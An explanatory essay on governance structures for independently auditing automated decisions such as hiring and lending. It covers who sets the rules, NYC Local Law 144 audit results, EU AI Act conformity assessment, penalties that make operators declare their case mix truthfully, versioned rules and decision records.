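# Governance structures for independent verification of automated consequential decisions

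## Who sets the rules and decides which systems they cover

An auditor can check whether a lender was right to refuse a loan only if someone has defined what a right refusal is. The declaring authority is the body entitled to do this. It issues a regime, which is the set of rules, criteria, error limits, scope and dates that an auditor later checks decisions against. The authority both writes the criteria and decides which systems they apply to, two powers that laws tend to bundle together. Coverage gets less attention but probably matters more, because an auditor has nothing to examine when an operator is outside the regime, whereas an operator that breaks even a badly written rule leaves evidence of having done so.

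### Six candidates for declaring authority

A legislature has the best claim to decide which harms count, because it can bind every operator and voters can remove its members. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes that lawmakers set the criteria for which systems need an independent evaluation. The criteria it lists include the severity and reversibility of the harm, the sensitivity of the data, the system's autonomy, the number and vulnerability of the people it affects, whether those people can contest a decision, and whether existing oversight could be enough. But legislatures write in general terms, and companies with money at stake try to narrow them. Comparing the first bill with the final rule shows whether the definition of a covered system shrank. A government that legislates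 for its own benefits system also has an operator's conflict of interest.

A sector regulator, such as a banking supervisor, knows the industry, can demand documents and can revise a rule without waiting for a parliament. But its budget is limited, so over time it comes to favour rules it can afford to enforce, and it applies them only as strictly as its budget allows. An outsider can detect this by repeating some of the regulator's own reviews. If the outsider finds many problems where the regulator found hardly any, the rules have become a formality.

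Standards bodies are committees, usually made up mostly of industry engineers, that write technical specifications. They can write a test that two different laboratories would run the same way, which legislators mostly can't. But attending committee meetings for years is expensive, so mainly the regulated firms attend, and a decision about how much harm is acceptable can pass unnoticed as an engineering detail. A standard is suspect if it prescribes the paperwork for managing risk but sets no level of harm at which a system fails.

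A system's operator knows it best and can update the criteria fastest. That is good enough for many tools, and Kalkar and colleagues accept that internal testing sometimes suffices. The problem with letting operators set the criteria for consequential decisions is that, even without bad faith, they pick criteria their systems already meet, because those are the ones they have been measuring. Symptoms include a pass rate that never changes and, worse, criteria that change shortly after bad results.

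The operator and its suppliers could also set the criteria by contract. Contracts apply across borders and cover details that no statute would. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, want public bodies to use procurement contracts to guarantee access to documentation, change logs, incident reports and independent testing. However, a loan applicant is not a party to the contract between a lender and its supplier. If that contract penalizes downtime but not wrongly refusing an applicant, it protects only the companies that signed it.

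The remaining option is a board that includes affected people. *Code & conduct* (Groves, 2024), a report for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute on data and AI, recommends close consultation with unions, workers and advocacy groups over hiring tools. It suggests they might also sit on the body that sets standards and decides which systems are in scope. One reason to include affected people is fairness. Another is that people whom a system has turned away know of failures that never reach the operator's data. Boards like this fail by becoming symbolic. They meet after the operator has chosen the objective, have no money for technical help, and record objections that change nothing.

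No single party seems fit to make all of these decisions. It seems most defensible for the legislature to choose which harms the rules address and which systems they cover, with affected people taking part when it revises those choices. A regulator working with a standards body would then set the test methods. Operators and suppliers can add stricter terms. New York City and the European Union divide these powers differently, and the results are far better documented in New York.

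### New York City fixed the arithmetic

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers software that scores, ranks or sorts people for hiring or promotion. Employers must notify candidates at least ten business days before using such a tool, have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, and publish a summary of the results. Enforcement began in July 2023.

The law left the test itself to the city's consumer and worker protection agency, which settled it in the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). The auditor first works out a selection rate for each group, meaning the share of its members whom the tool advances. Then:

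impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

In an example from *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), 100 men and 100 women apply, and the tool advances 50 men and 40 women. The selection rates are 0.5 for men and 0.4 for women, so the women's impact ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. Where a tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor does the same calculation with the share of each group that scores above the median. The rule requires separate ratios for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for the combinations of the two.

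US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below four-fifths (0.8) as evidence of adverse impact, though only as a rule of thumb. New York City's Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without violating it, although other discrimination law would still apply.

Some of the auditors Groves interviewed praised the procedure as straightforward, but it is narrow. It covers neither age nor disability, and it compares groups but does not test whether any individual decision was correct. Suppose, for example, that an invented lender automatically refuses 20,000 loan applications a year. If 25,000 men and 25,000 women apply and it refuses 10,000 of each, the impact ratio is 1.0 whether 50 or 5,000 of those refusals were wrong.

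### Employers decided whether the law applied to them

The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the final rule, a tool meets that test if the employer relies on its output alone, weights the output more than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgment.

These facts all concern the employer's internal process, and nobody outside can see them. Suppose a similar rule covered loans, and the invented lender gave its automated score a weight of 40%, with 30% each for income and existing debt. The score outweighs each of the other criteria, so the system is covered. If the lender changed the weights to a third each, no criterion would outweigh another, and all 20,000 refusals would no longer be covered, even though the lender would be running the same model and refusing most of the same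 people. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) makes the equivalent point about hiring: two employers with identical models can have different legal duties, depending on how each describes its process. One of Groves's interviewees said of the loophole that "there's always a human that ultimately clicks something".

Groves traces changes in the definition to lobbying by large employers and vendors during the public comment rounds. The agency's notice lists a modified definition "to ensure greater focus" among the changes to its first draft. The duty to get an audit also moved from the vendors who build the tools to the employers who use them. Lobbying may not fully explain this second change. Wright and colleagues note that a city has power over employers within its limits but very little over a software company elsewhere. The employers given this duty often lacked the data an audit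 needs.

To find out how employers used this discretion, Wright and colleagues recruited 155 Cornell students to act as job seekers. The researchers randomly sampled 391 employers, mainly from those that had recently hired Cornell graduates. In October and November 2023, the students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles for an audit report or a notice to candidates.

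| Employers | Number | Audit reports | Notices to candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

The 95% of employers without a published audit may not all be breaking the law, and the researchers avoid claiming that they are. An employer may have no such tool, have concluded that its tool falls outside the definition, be waiting for an auditor, or have withheld an unfavorable audit. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which the public can count the employers that comply but not those that don't, because nobody knows how many the law covers. When the team wrote to employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them. One employer had published an audit with a disclaimer saying that the law did not cover its tool.

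The published audits may also make the tools look fairer than they are. Of the 386 impact ratios in the reports that Wright and colleagues collected, only nine fell below 0.8. Yet in a companion study, people working in the audit industry said that many tools on the market, if not most, would fall below 0.8, and several said that clients had paid for audits and then declined to post them. Clients have an incentive to withhold poor results, because a missing audit risks a fine of up to $1,500 a day from an agency that rarely imposed one, while a published ratio of 0.7 would help anyone bringing a discrimination suit.

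Gerchick and colleagues later gathered every audit they could find up to November 2024, a total of 44 reports covering 116 audits. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio fell below 0.8. This conflicts less with the nine out of 386 than it seems to, because a single audit contains many ratios and only one has to be low for the audit to count towards the 53%. The later collection is also much larger.

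Their more damaging finding concerns missing data. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had no recorded race or sex, and the calculation leaves such people out. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter. If *s* members of a group were selected out of *n* who applied, and *x* applicants are of unknown group, then the group's true selection rate lies between *s* ÷ (*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) ÷ (*n* + *x*). In the earlier example, 40 of 100 women were selected. If there were also ten applicants of unknown sex, and all ten were women whom the tool rejected, the women's rate would be 40 ÷ 110, or 0.36, and their impact ratio would drop to 0.73. If all ten were women who advanced, the ratio would rise to 0.91. Across the audits that disclosed the numbers, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 on the least favourable assumption. The researchers acknowledge that this assumption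 is extreme, and when they instead assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the figure was 28%.

The rule makes matters worse by letting an auditor pool data from several employers and several kinds of job, which can hide disparities within each job. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women for warehouse jobs, and the reverse for office jobs. The ratio for the less favoured sex is 0.6 in each job, but the pooled ratio is 1.0. A Stanford study, reported by Dunham (2026) in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, showed that hiring tools can pass bias audits and still discriminate by race and role.

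The Ada Lovelace Institute and the research group Data & Society studied the same regime from the auditors' side between June 2023 and January 2024. (Groves gives the size of the study both as 15 interviews with 17 people and as 17 interviews with 15.) They found that only about 20 of the city's roughly 200,000 employers had published an audit, and they judged the scope "narrow and gameable". One interviewee compared the law to the first pancake, which always comes out badly. But the law had produced a standard test where none existed, and auditors said it had pushed some companies into broader checks on their AI that they might otherwise have skipped.

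Better enforcement might have prevented some of the problems with Local Law 144, New York City's AI hiring law. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and judged it ineffective. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), city staff reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. The Comptroller's staff also placed test calls to the city's complaint line, and 75% of the calls never reached the right agency. On one call, the operator told the caller to take the complaint to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

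The gap between seventeen and one shows that the regulator's oversight was becoming a formality. But the 32 companies came from lists, compiled by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, of employers that had published audits. The comparison therefore could not detect employers that had decided, without saying so, that they were exempt.

The agency accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. Timko and Schmidt, whose own firm carries out these audits and so has an interest in strict enforcement, report that the agency declined to set up a process for finding violations beyond complaints. The agency cited limited resources and said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. But non-compliance is invisible under this law, so the agency would be unlikely to see such evidence even if non-compliance were widespread. Wright and colleagues read the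 law as giving the agency no power to investigate proactively, while the Comptroller concluded that it had the power and seldom used it.

WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the agency has since gained a bigger budget, more staff, a new research and analytics division, and a new commissioner with a record of aggressive enforcement at the Federal Trade Commission. The firm advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. More inspectors should help, but under the 2023 definition an inspector who finds a tool still has to establish how heavily the employer weighted its score.

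Whether a system is covered could depend on the decision's effect on the person, which an outsider can observe, rather than on how the employer reached the decision. Kalkar and colleagues similarly argue that the need for verification depends on the context of use, so the same model may need it when screening job applicants but not when drafting emails. The rules could also require operators that consider themselves exempt to file a claim of exemption. Failing to file could then not be mistaken for such a claim.

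### The European Union kept the list and gave away the check

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, comes closer to this. The legislators listed the high-risk uses themselves, in an annex that includes filtering job applications and evaluating a person's creditworthiness. For these uses, the Act sets general requirements on matters such as risk management, data quality, logging, human oversight and accuracy. European standards bodies, chiefly CEN and CENELEC, draft the detailed technical standards at the request of the European Commission. Once the Commission has published a reference to a standard in the EU's official journal, a provider that follows the standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers. The Act defines a provider as whoever develops a system or markets it under their own name, so a lender that builds its own scoring model is both provider and operator.

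The provider first classifies its own system, and may conclude that a listed system is not high-risk because, for example, it only performs a narrow procedural task or prepares for a human assessment. This partly resembles New York's loophole, but the Act as adopted attaches two conditions that New York's law lacks. First, the provider must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database, which creates a record of the claimed exemption that an authority can challenge. Second, a listed system that profiles people can never be exempt. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, including their economic situation. Credit scoring does this, so the hypothetical lender could not become exempt by having a clerk approve each decision.

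For most listed uses, including hiring and credit, the EU AI Act prescribes internal control, which means the provider checks its own system before putting it on the market. The provider examines its quality management system and technical documentation, satisfies itself that they meet the requirements, and signs a declaration of conformity. This is not independent verification, because the provider controls the evidence, the assessor and the result. A notified body, an outside assessor designated by a national authority, is involved mainly for biometric systems, and even then the provider may choose internal control if it has fully applied the relevant standards. AI inside regulated products such as medical devices follows those products' own procedures, which often do involve a notified body. Public authorities can inspect a system once it is on the market.

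Affected people get a modest role. The Act requires some operators to assess a system's impact on fundamental rights before using it, but Ragnedda and Ruiu point out that the Act encourages the participation of affected groups only "where appropriate".

Relying on standards also led to a delay that New York never faced. The high-risk duties for listed uses were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the standards were not ready. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the duties until they were, but no later than December 2, 2027 for listed uses and August 2, 2028 for AI inside regulated products. Ragnedda and Ruiu wrote that by August 2026 a political agreement had postponed the high-risk requirements while work on standards and guidance continued. They see a chance to use the extra time to improve the assessments. They may be right, but it is awkward that a law's starting date came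 to depend on the pace of technical committees that voters cannot remove.

### A sound audit of the wrong objective

All of this assumes that the rules aim at the right thing. Ragnedda and Ruiu describe a well-known case from US health care in which the target was wrong. A 2019 study in *Science* examined a commercial algorithm that health systems used to pick patients for extra care. The algorithm predicted each patient's future health costs and treated the prediction as a measure of need. But less money had been going to Black patients than to white patients with comparable illnesses, so Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. Using a closer measure of need would have raised the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

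An auditor who compared predicted costs with actual costs would have found little wrong, because the model was good at predicting costs. Ragnedda and Ruiu worry that an audit in such a case does harm, because it publicly certifies a political choice about what to predict.

More data of the same kind would not have exposed the problem either. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, set out why. Write *o* for everything on record, such as costs, and *z* for the thing nobody recorded, such as need. Any theory of how the two relate can be written as *q*(*z* | *o*), the probability of each level of need given the record. Combined with the distribution of the records, *p*(*o*), it gives a complete account of the world:

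*p*(*o*, *z*) = *p*(*o*) × *q*(*z* | *o*)

Summing over all possible levels of need gives the same *p*(*o*) for any starting *q*. A theory in which low spending means good health therefore fits the cost records as well as one in which low spending means poor access to doctors. Choosing between them requires outside evidence, such as clinical measurements, or an assumption that somebody is prepared to defend.

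The invented lender can make the same mistake. Suppose its declared rule is to refuse anyone on whom it expects to lose money, and 3,000 of its 20,000 refusals go to people who would repay in full but so early that the loan earns almost nothing. A refusal is wrong if the declared rules do not support it on the applicant's true facts, so these 3,000 refusals are all correct. If the declared rule were instead to refuse only people unlikely to repay, all 3,000 would be wrong, and at least 15% of the lender's refusals would be wrong. An auditor working from the same files would therefore reach very different findings depending on which rule the lender had declared before the audit.

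The objection is right, but it applies more to careless declaring than to auditing. The remedy has to come earlier, when the declaring authority approves the objective. Ragnedda and Ruiu would require a record of who chose the objective, which alternatives they considered and which proxies they used. Mukundan and colleagues would have the institution state precisely what it claims about a person, produce evidence for that claim, and limit the system's use to what the evidence supports. Article 10(2)(d) of the AI Act already provides a basis for this, since it covers assumptions about what the data measure and represent. Unfortunately, under internal control, the provider that made those assumptions is also the first to judge them.

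### Should auditors choose which risks matter?

Kalkar and colleagues think an auditor should apply criteria set by lawmakers, not decide for itself which risks call for intervention. An auditor with the last word on what to test might catch something the declaring authority missed, such as the difference between cost and need, but in their view its choices would invite suspicion of ideological bias. A bill introduced in Ohio in December 2025 would license verification organisations to assess whichever risks they choose, so an operator could shop for the one with the least demanding list. Connecticut's pilot programme, enacted in May 2026, instead requires verifiers to use risk and harm standards set by the state.

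One objection is that people who do not understand the systems write rules that nobody can test, and New York's experience partly supports it. The impact ratio divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate, so it can never exceed 1. Yet Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio above 1 in 54% of the audits, mostly because auditors disagreed about which groups to count when picking the highest. At least one audit used applicant scores from a random number generator. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that the city's rules left the auditor, or some future standards body, to decide how to get access to the system, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Auditors made up their own criteria. BABL AI's *Conducting third-party audits for automated employment decision tools* describes the firm's own scheme, which also tests a company's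 governance and risk assessment and ends in a pass, a fail or a request for minor remediation. To its credit, BABL AI publishes its criteria, but no public body chose them.

The obvious compromise is for lawmakers to choose which harms to address and for technicians to choose the methods. This mostly works. Auditors can report that a rule is untestable, or that they have found a serious risk the rules don't cover, without gaining any power to change the pass mark.

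The line between harms and methods is not always clear, however. New York's final rule lets an auditor leave out the impact ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The statistical reason is a good one, since a single result can shift a small group's ratio sharply. In the agency's worked example, the tool advances 7 of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79; advancing one more would have raised it to 0.90. Yet across the audits that Wright and colleagues studied, the exclusion removed 20% of all the impact ratios, and most of those belonged to indigenous groups. A choice that seemed purely statistical determined which groups' ratios the public would see. The rule does require the auditor to justify each exclusion and publish the group's raw numbers, so readers can tell who is missing. Consulting the affected groups about the 2% threshold would have been better still.

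## Writing the rules so that compliance can be tested

Once the declaring authority has chosen an objective, it has to write rules specific enough that an audit could show an operator had broken them. No audit could refute a lender's promise that "our refusals are accurate and fair". "Fewer than 5% of refusals are wrong" is better, but the lender could still argue afterwards about which version of its model and which applicants the promise covered, how sure the auditor had to be, and how long the promise lasted.

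deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, closes off most of these arguments with a "conformance claim", a filing with eight parts. The invented lender might fill it in like this:

| Symbol | Meaning | The lender's entry |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | Frozen configuration | One version of the credit model, with its cut-off score and data feeds |
| *q̂* | Declared mix of cases | The shares of refusals that go to people with irregular earnings and to everyone else |
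| *τ* | Error limit | Fewer than 5% of refusals are wrong |
| *α* | Certification level | At most a 2.5% chance that the audit passes a system whose error rate is 5% or more |
| *β* | Monitoring level | At most a 5% chance of a false alarm in later monitoring |
| *H* | Horizon | 20,000 refusals, or about a year |
| *π*<sub>f</sub> | Fallback | Loan officers decide |
| *Π* | Permitted policies | The system may refuse an application or refer it to a loan officer, but may not move its own cut-off |

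The configuration is identified by a digest, a short code computed from the system's files that changes if anyone alters them. The lender must switch to the fallback if monitoring raises an alarm, the digest no longer matches or the horizon runs out. deVadoss points out that the EU AI Act's conformity assessment sets no confidence level. Certificates from notified bodies expire after at most four or five years, depending on the kind of system, but a lender that assesses its own credit model doesn't need one.

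deVadoss would have the operator declare its configuration and mix, and the regulator fix the certification level. The error limit should come from the declaring authority too. The authority also has to define "wrong", because the claim only counts failures. It counts them all equally, so wrongly refusing a mortgage weighs no more than wrongly refusing a $500 loan.

### How to pass by misdescribing the cases

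Suppose 4,000 of the lender's 20,000 refusals go to people with irregular earnings, such as freelancers and seasonal workers. The model is inaccurate on such incomes, and 20% of these refusals are wrong. Of the other 16,000 refusals, 2% are wrong. That makes 800 + 320 = 1,120 wrong refusals, a rate of 5.6%, which puts the lender over its limit.

Now suppose the lender declares that irregular earners are only 5% of its refusals:

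0.05 × 20% + 0.95 × 2% = 2.9%

The lender is still wrongly refusing the same 1,120 people. But in deVadoss's model the auditor draws test cases in the declared proportions, so the audit would also tend to find an error rate of about 2.9%. With the paper's usual settings, the auditor tests 400 cases and passes the system if at most 11 are wrong. The lender's chance of passing rises from about 0.5% with the true mix to about 51% with the false one. The lender may not be lying, since it might have filed last year's mix and then attracted more freelancers.

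deVadoss's remedy is to charge the operator for the gap between the mix it declared and the cases that actually arrive. The charge uses the quadratic score, which G. W. Brier introduced in 1950 for grading weather forecasts. For each real case, the regulator takes each category's declared share, subtracts 1 if the case belongs to that category and 0 if it doesn't, squares the result, and adds up the squares.

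Let *x* be the declared share of irregular earners and *t* the true share. A refusal of an irregular earner then scores 2(1 − *x*)², and any other refusal scores 2*x*². The average score is

*t* × 2(1 − *x*)² + (1 − *t*) × 2*x*² = 2(*x* − *t*)² + 2*t*(1 − *t*)

The term 2*t*(1 − *t*) does not depend on what the lender declares. The term 2(*x* − *t*)² is zero when *x* = *t* and positive otherwise, so declaring the truth gives the lowest expected score. For this lender, declaring 20% scores 0.32 on average and declaring 5% scores 0.365. The same algebra works with any number of categories.

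The regulator multiplies the score by a penalty weight, *λ*. If passing is worth *V* to the lender, declaring 5% instead of 20% gains it about 0.5*V* and adds 0.045*λ* to its penalty. This misstatement is profitable unless *λ* is more than about 11 times *V*. At 12 times *V*, no large misstatement is profitable, but the lender still does best by declaring about 19.5%.

Raising *λ* further shrinks that last half-point but never removes it. Halving a small misstatement roughly halves the gain but quarters the penalty, so some misstatement is always small enough to be worth making. The penalty still limits how far the lender will misstate its mix. The lender can never gain more than *V*, so it will never accept an extra penalty above *V*, and the squared errors in its declared mix cannot add up to more than *V* ÷ *λ*. That limit may be good enough, since declaring 19.5% hides only about 20 of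 the 1,120 wrong refusals.

At 12 times *V*, the penalty would presumably deter even an honest lender from applying, because the lender would pay 12 × 0.32 = 3.84 times what passing is worth. The regulator could fix this by subtracting the part of the score that depends only on the real mix, which would leave the incentive intact.

All of deVadoss's evidence is synthetic. The paper simulates 500 deployments, each with eight kinds of case. Among deployments whose true error rate exceeded the limit, misdeclaring the mix of cases raised the average chance of passing from 0.2% to 45.7%. With a penalty weight of ten times *V*, the chance fell back to about 0.2%. So the mechanism works on operators that maximise their payoff under the paper's formula, but nobody has yet tried it on a real lender.

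Someone other than the lender must also observe the real mix. deVadoss suggests cloud logs and app-store data, but these are unlikely to reveal whether an applicant's earnings are irregular. The lender's software would normally assign that label, so the lender could reach its declared 5% by relabelling applicants. The regime should define the category by something an outsider can check, such as how much the income on an applicant's bank statements varies from month to month. The audit would depend much less on the declared mix if it used a sealed sample, which is a random set of real refusals that the auditor chooses in advance and keeps secret until the lender has made them. But without a separate test of irregular earners, a low overall error rate could still hide the 20% error rate among them.

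### Who may change the rules, and from when

A lender that can edit the rules can lower its measured error rate without misdescribing any cases. Suppose the rules require it to lend to anyone who earns at least $30,000 and meets the other conditions, and that 600 of its 1,120 wrong refusals went to people earning between $30,000 and $35,000. If the lender could raise the threshold to $35,000 in December and backdate the change to January, those 600 refusals would count as correct. Its error rate would fall from 5.6% to 2.6%, although none of those 600 applicants would have received a loan.

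Only the declaring authority should be able to change the criteria, and a change should apply only to decisions made after its publication. The operator can propose amendments and hold itself to stricter terms. Sometimes an authority will need to grant a temporary exception. Under *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, each exception needs a recorded reason, a named approver and an expiry date, and granting one doesn't change the strength of the evidence for any claim.

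Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue in *Law at the Speed of AI* that a legal record needs two dates, one showing when a provision applied to the act and the other showing which version of the provision was in force when someone evaluated the act. An auditor who reviews a March refusal in September should apply the March rule. Legislatures sometimes change the law retrospectively, but a reader with both dates can still see whether the refusal broke the rule as it stood in March.

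But the ban on retroactive change should not protect mistakes in the code. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (Xiao and Cai, 2026) audited nine public benchmarks that test whether AI systems can apply written policies. One uses a tax form on which the taxpayer must enter zero if a certain line is negative. The program that produced the official answers left out that step. In one case the line came to −$1,090, and the program calculated a refund of $387 for a taxpayer who owed $703. Restoring the step changed 27 of the 300 official answers.

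The tax rule had stayed the same, so correcting the old answers was right. A regime could likewise require auditors to re-judge past decisions with the corrected code when the authority fixes code that misstated a rule, but not when it changes the rule.

### Why the operator's rule file proves little

The authority should sign each version of the rules so that an auditor can tell who issued it and whether anyone has altered it since. But a valid signature on one file doesn't show that the auditor has all the files. *Beyond Policy Engines* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem for policy engines, programs that compare a proposed action with a set of rules and return a result such as "allow" or "deny".

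Suppose a refusal must satisfy both the lender's credit policy and a banking supervisor's rule on irregular income, and the policy permits a particular refusal that the rule forbids. If the lender gives the engine only the credit policy, the engine will apply it correctly and return "allow". The fault lies in letting the lender choose which rules the engine checks.

Before looking at any supplied files, Wang and colleagues would therefore work out which sources must take part. Each required source has a slot, and only a file with the right issuer, revision and digest can fill it. The slot remains when its file is missing or out of date, so a lender couldn't escape the supervisor's rule by failing to load it. A proposed new set of decision-makers also can't approve its own appointment. This means the lender's auditor should get the list of required rules and their current versions from a register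 that the declaring authority keeps.

This doesn't guarantee completeness, because signatures and digests can't show that the authority forgot to list a rule. The team, which works at a security company, tested parts of the design on 72 scenarios with two widely used policy engines. A later review found that both the team's checking program and the separate program meant to verify it could approve a payment request with a required field missing, so agreement between the two was weak evidence that a request followed the rules.

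### When a changed system needs a new declaration

For deVadoss, any change to the configuration ends the claim. This rule is easy to enforce by checking whether the digests match, but it requires a lot of auditing. A lender that updated its software every week and needed a 400-case audit each time would need 20,800 refusals judged a year, which is more refusals than it issues.

The EU AI Act requires a new assessment only after a "substantial modification", which broadly means a change that the provider did not plan for in its first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. The EU has since passed a law postponing the Act's high-risk duties, according to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, and the law firm Arthur Cox gives December 2, 2027 as the new deadline for listed uses.

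Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, shows how unclear the test for a substantial modification is with the example of a retailer that buys a tool to screen applicants for entry-level jobs. Using the tool to decide which existing staff to promote, with new data and video analysis, would probably count as a substantial modification. But the retailer might instead retrain the tool on the latest year of applications, lower the shortlist cut-off on the vendor's settings page, or use it for every advertised job. The vendor might also replace the underlying model. Any of these changes could affect who gets an interview, and it is uncertain which would count.

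Whether a later change requires a new assessment depends largely on what the provider planned for in its first one. Schnurr observes that providers can choose strategically how broadly to define those plans. A lender could list "periodic retraining and threshold adjustment" as planned changes and never face a new assessment. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported the think tank series that includes Schnurr's paper, but this point is not flattering to industry.

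The rules should probably require a new version number and digest for every change, but a new declaration only for changes that alter decisions. The lender could run last year's applications through the old and new versions and report how many outcomes differ, in total and among irregular earners. The declaring authority would decide in advance how many differences require a new declaration. Moving the cut-off would probably require one, and a security patch probably wouldn't. A change of purpose should always require a new declaration, because last year's applications can't be used to test a use the system didn't have.

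This test can miss the effects of changes made in other systems. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital updates its surgical risk model, and a separate warning system that relies on the model's scores becomes less accurate even though nobody has changed it. A lender that buys scores from a credit bureau faces a similar risk. Its declaration should name the version of each outside score, and its contracts should require suppliers to announce changes.

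### Exact rules and rules that need judgement

A computer can check some rules without interpreting them. Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, contrasts a duty to keep logs for 24 months, which a few lines of code can check, with a duty to make an "adequate" disclosure, where no code can settle whether the duty was met. Many rules contain both kinds of condition. If a firm must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days, a computer can count the days, but somebody has to judge which conflicts are material.

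Exact rules are much easier to audit because anyone can run the same rule on the same inputs and get the same result. Governments have started publishing some of their rules as code. Blycha and colleagues mention the French public finance administration, which has coded parts of its tax law in Catala, a language that places each line of code beside the statutory text it implements. Most such work is still at the pilot stage and covers prescriptive matters such as tax and benefit eligibility. *Unsnarling the Red Tape* (2026) likewise finds relatively few public collections of reusable, executable compliance rules.

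Even when rules are exact, checking compliance takes more than comparing final answers. In one of Xiao and Cai's cases, a program should have given a taxpayer and her dependent father $2,000 each in exemptions. It counted the father twice and left out the taxpayer, so the total still came to $4,000. To catch this, an auditor would have to check the steps or try cases in which the two errors don't cancel out.

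Rhodes's experiments suggest that it is unwise to let an AI model sort the exact conditions from the rest. Four models classified 832 conditions and agreed almost perfectly on obvious cases, but much less on regulatory text. On the rules of a deployed credit agent, they all erred in the same direction, labelling between 29% and 71% of the judgement conditions as checkable by code. Those percentages rest on only 24 conditions, and the models are no longer current, but a newer reasoning model that Rhodes added did worse, at 92%. Such errors are dangerous because nobody reviews a condition that the system has marked as settled.

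The credit agent's rules also include a condition that looks exact but isn't. It forbids the agent to record a customer's consent unless the customer has explicitly given it. A program could easily check the consent field, but the agent fills in that field itself, so the check would only confirm the agent's own account. Rhodes accepts only checks on fields the agent cannot write.

Drafters should therefore sort the conditions as they write the regime. One useful test is to give two reviewers the same record and see whether they reach the same answer. In one benchmark, Xiao and Cai found 279 groups of identical cases with conflicting labels. Some of these conflicts may be mistakes, but in others the record may not contain enough information to settle the question.

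Blycha and colleagues prefer to keep an open standard, such as "a satisfactory explanation of irregular income", and pair it with an exact rule about conduct. The lender's system might have to refer every applicant without two years of tax returns to a loan officer, who would then judge the explanation. If the authority instead replaced the standard with "two years of tax returns", a newly self-employed nurse with a signed contract would fail.

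A numerical threshold can also conceal a judgement. Mukundan and colleagues describe an employer that predicts how long applicants will stay in a job and rejects those with a short forecast, which it treats as a sign of poor diligence. A computer can check whether a forecast was below the threshold, but someone who knows the work has to judge whether the forecast measures diligence, since people also leave because of bad conditions or better offers.

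That leaves the choice of adjudicator, the person or body that decides whether a sampled decision was right or wrong under the regime. Blycha and colleagues would let the parties to a contract name a person, a model or both in advance, and would record the adjudicator's version with each determination. Naming the adjudicator in advance is right, but a loan applicant has no part in the lender's contracts, and deVadoss warns that an operator who controls the judging can corrupt even a well-designed audit. The declaring authority should therefore appoint the adjudicator before the first decision under the regime. For the lender, it could name a panel of experienced loan officers with no ties to the company, plus someone who knows how people with irregular earnings document their income. A model could help the panel sort files, but it may miss the same things as the system under review, so the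 panel should make the final decision.

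## Recording decisions so that an outsider can check them again

A panel judging a refusal needs a recorded evaluation, which is a stored record of how the lender tested that application against the regime, including the inputs, the version of the rules and the result. Jankov and Piernot (2026) write in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that businesses often log an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not the model version, prompt, settings or thresholds behind a particular result. Several suppliers may each hold part of the evidence.

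Suppose a freelance translator applies to the invented lender on March 3. The translator earns $34,000, which is above the regime's $30,000 minimum, and meets the other conditions. But the lender's software reads only one of the translator's two bank accounts, puts the income at $28,000 and refuses the loan. It is the lender's 3,400th refusal of the year, and the record might look like this:

| Part of the record | Entry |
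|---|---|
| Input | Annual income of $28,000, with the bank transactions behind it |
| Source | A bank-data service, March 3, 10:02 |
| Rule | Minimum income of $30,000, version 3, with its digest |
| Model | The income-reading software, its settings and its digest |
| Result | Refuse, because income is below the minimum |
| Signature | Made with the lender's key |
| Link | The hash of refusal 3,399 |

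### From the application to the log

The lender first records the inputs and their sources. An auditor can then trace the $28,000 to a particular bank feed, but cannot tell from the record that the feed left out an account.

Next, the lender records the exact versions of the rule and the model by storing their digests, also called hashes. The same file always produces the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. If the auditor hashes the archived rule and the result matches the record, the archived rule is the version the lender recorded. A match doesn't prove that the software was running that version on March 3.

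The software then refuses the application because $28,000 is less than $30,000. The record should include the intermediate steps, since two errors can cancel out and make the answer look correct, as in the tax program that Xiao and Cai examined.

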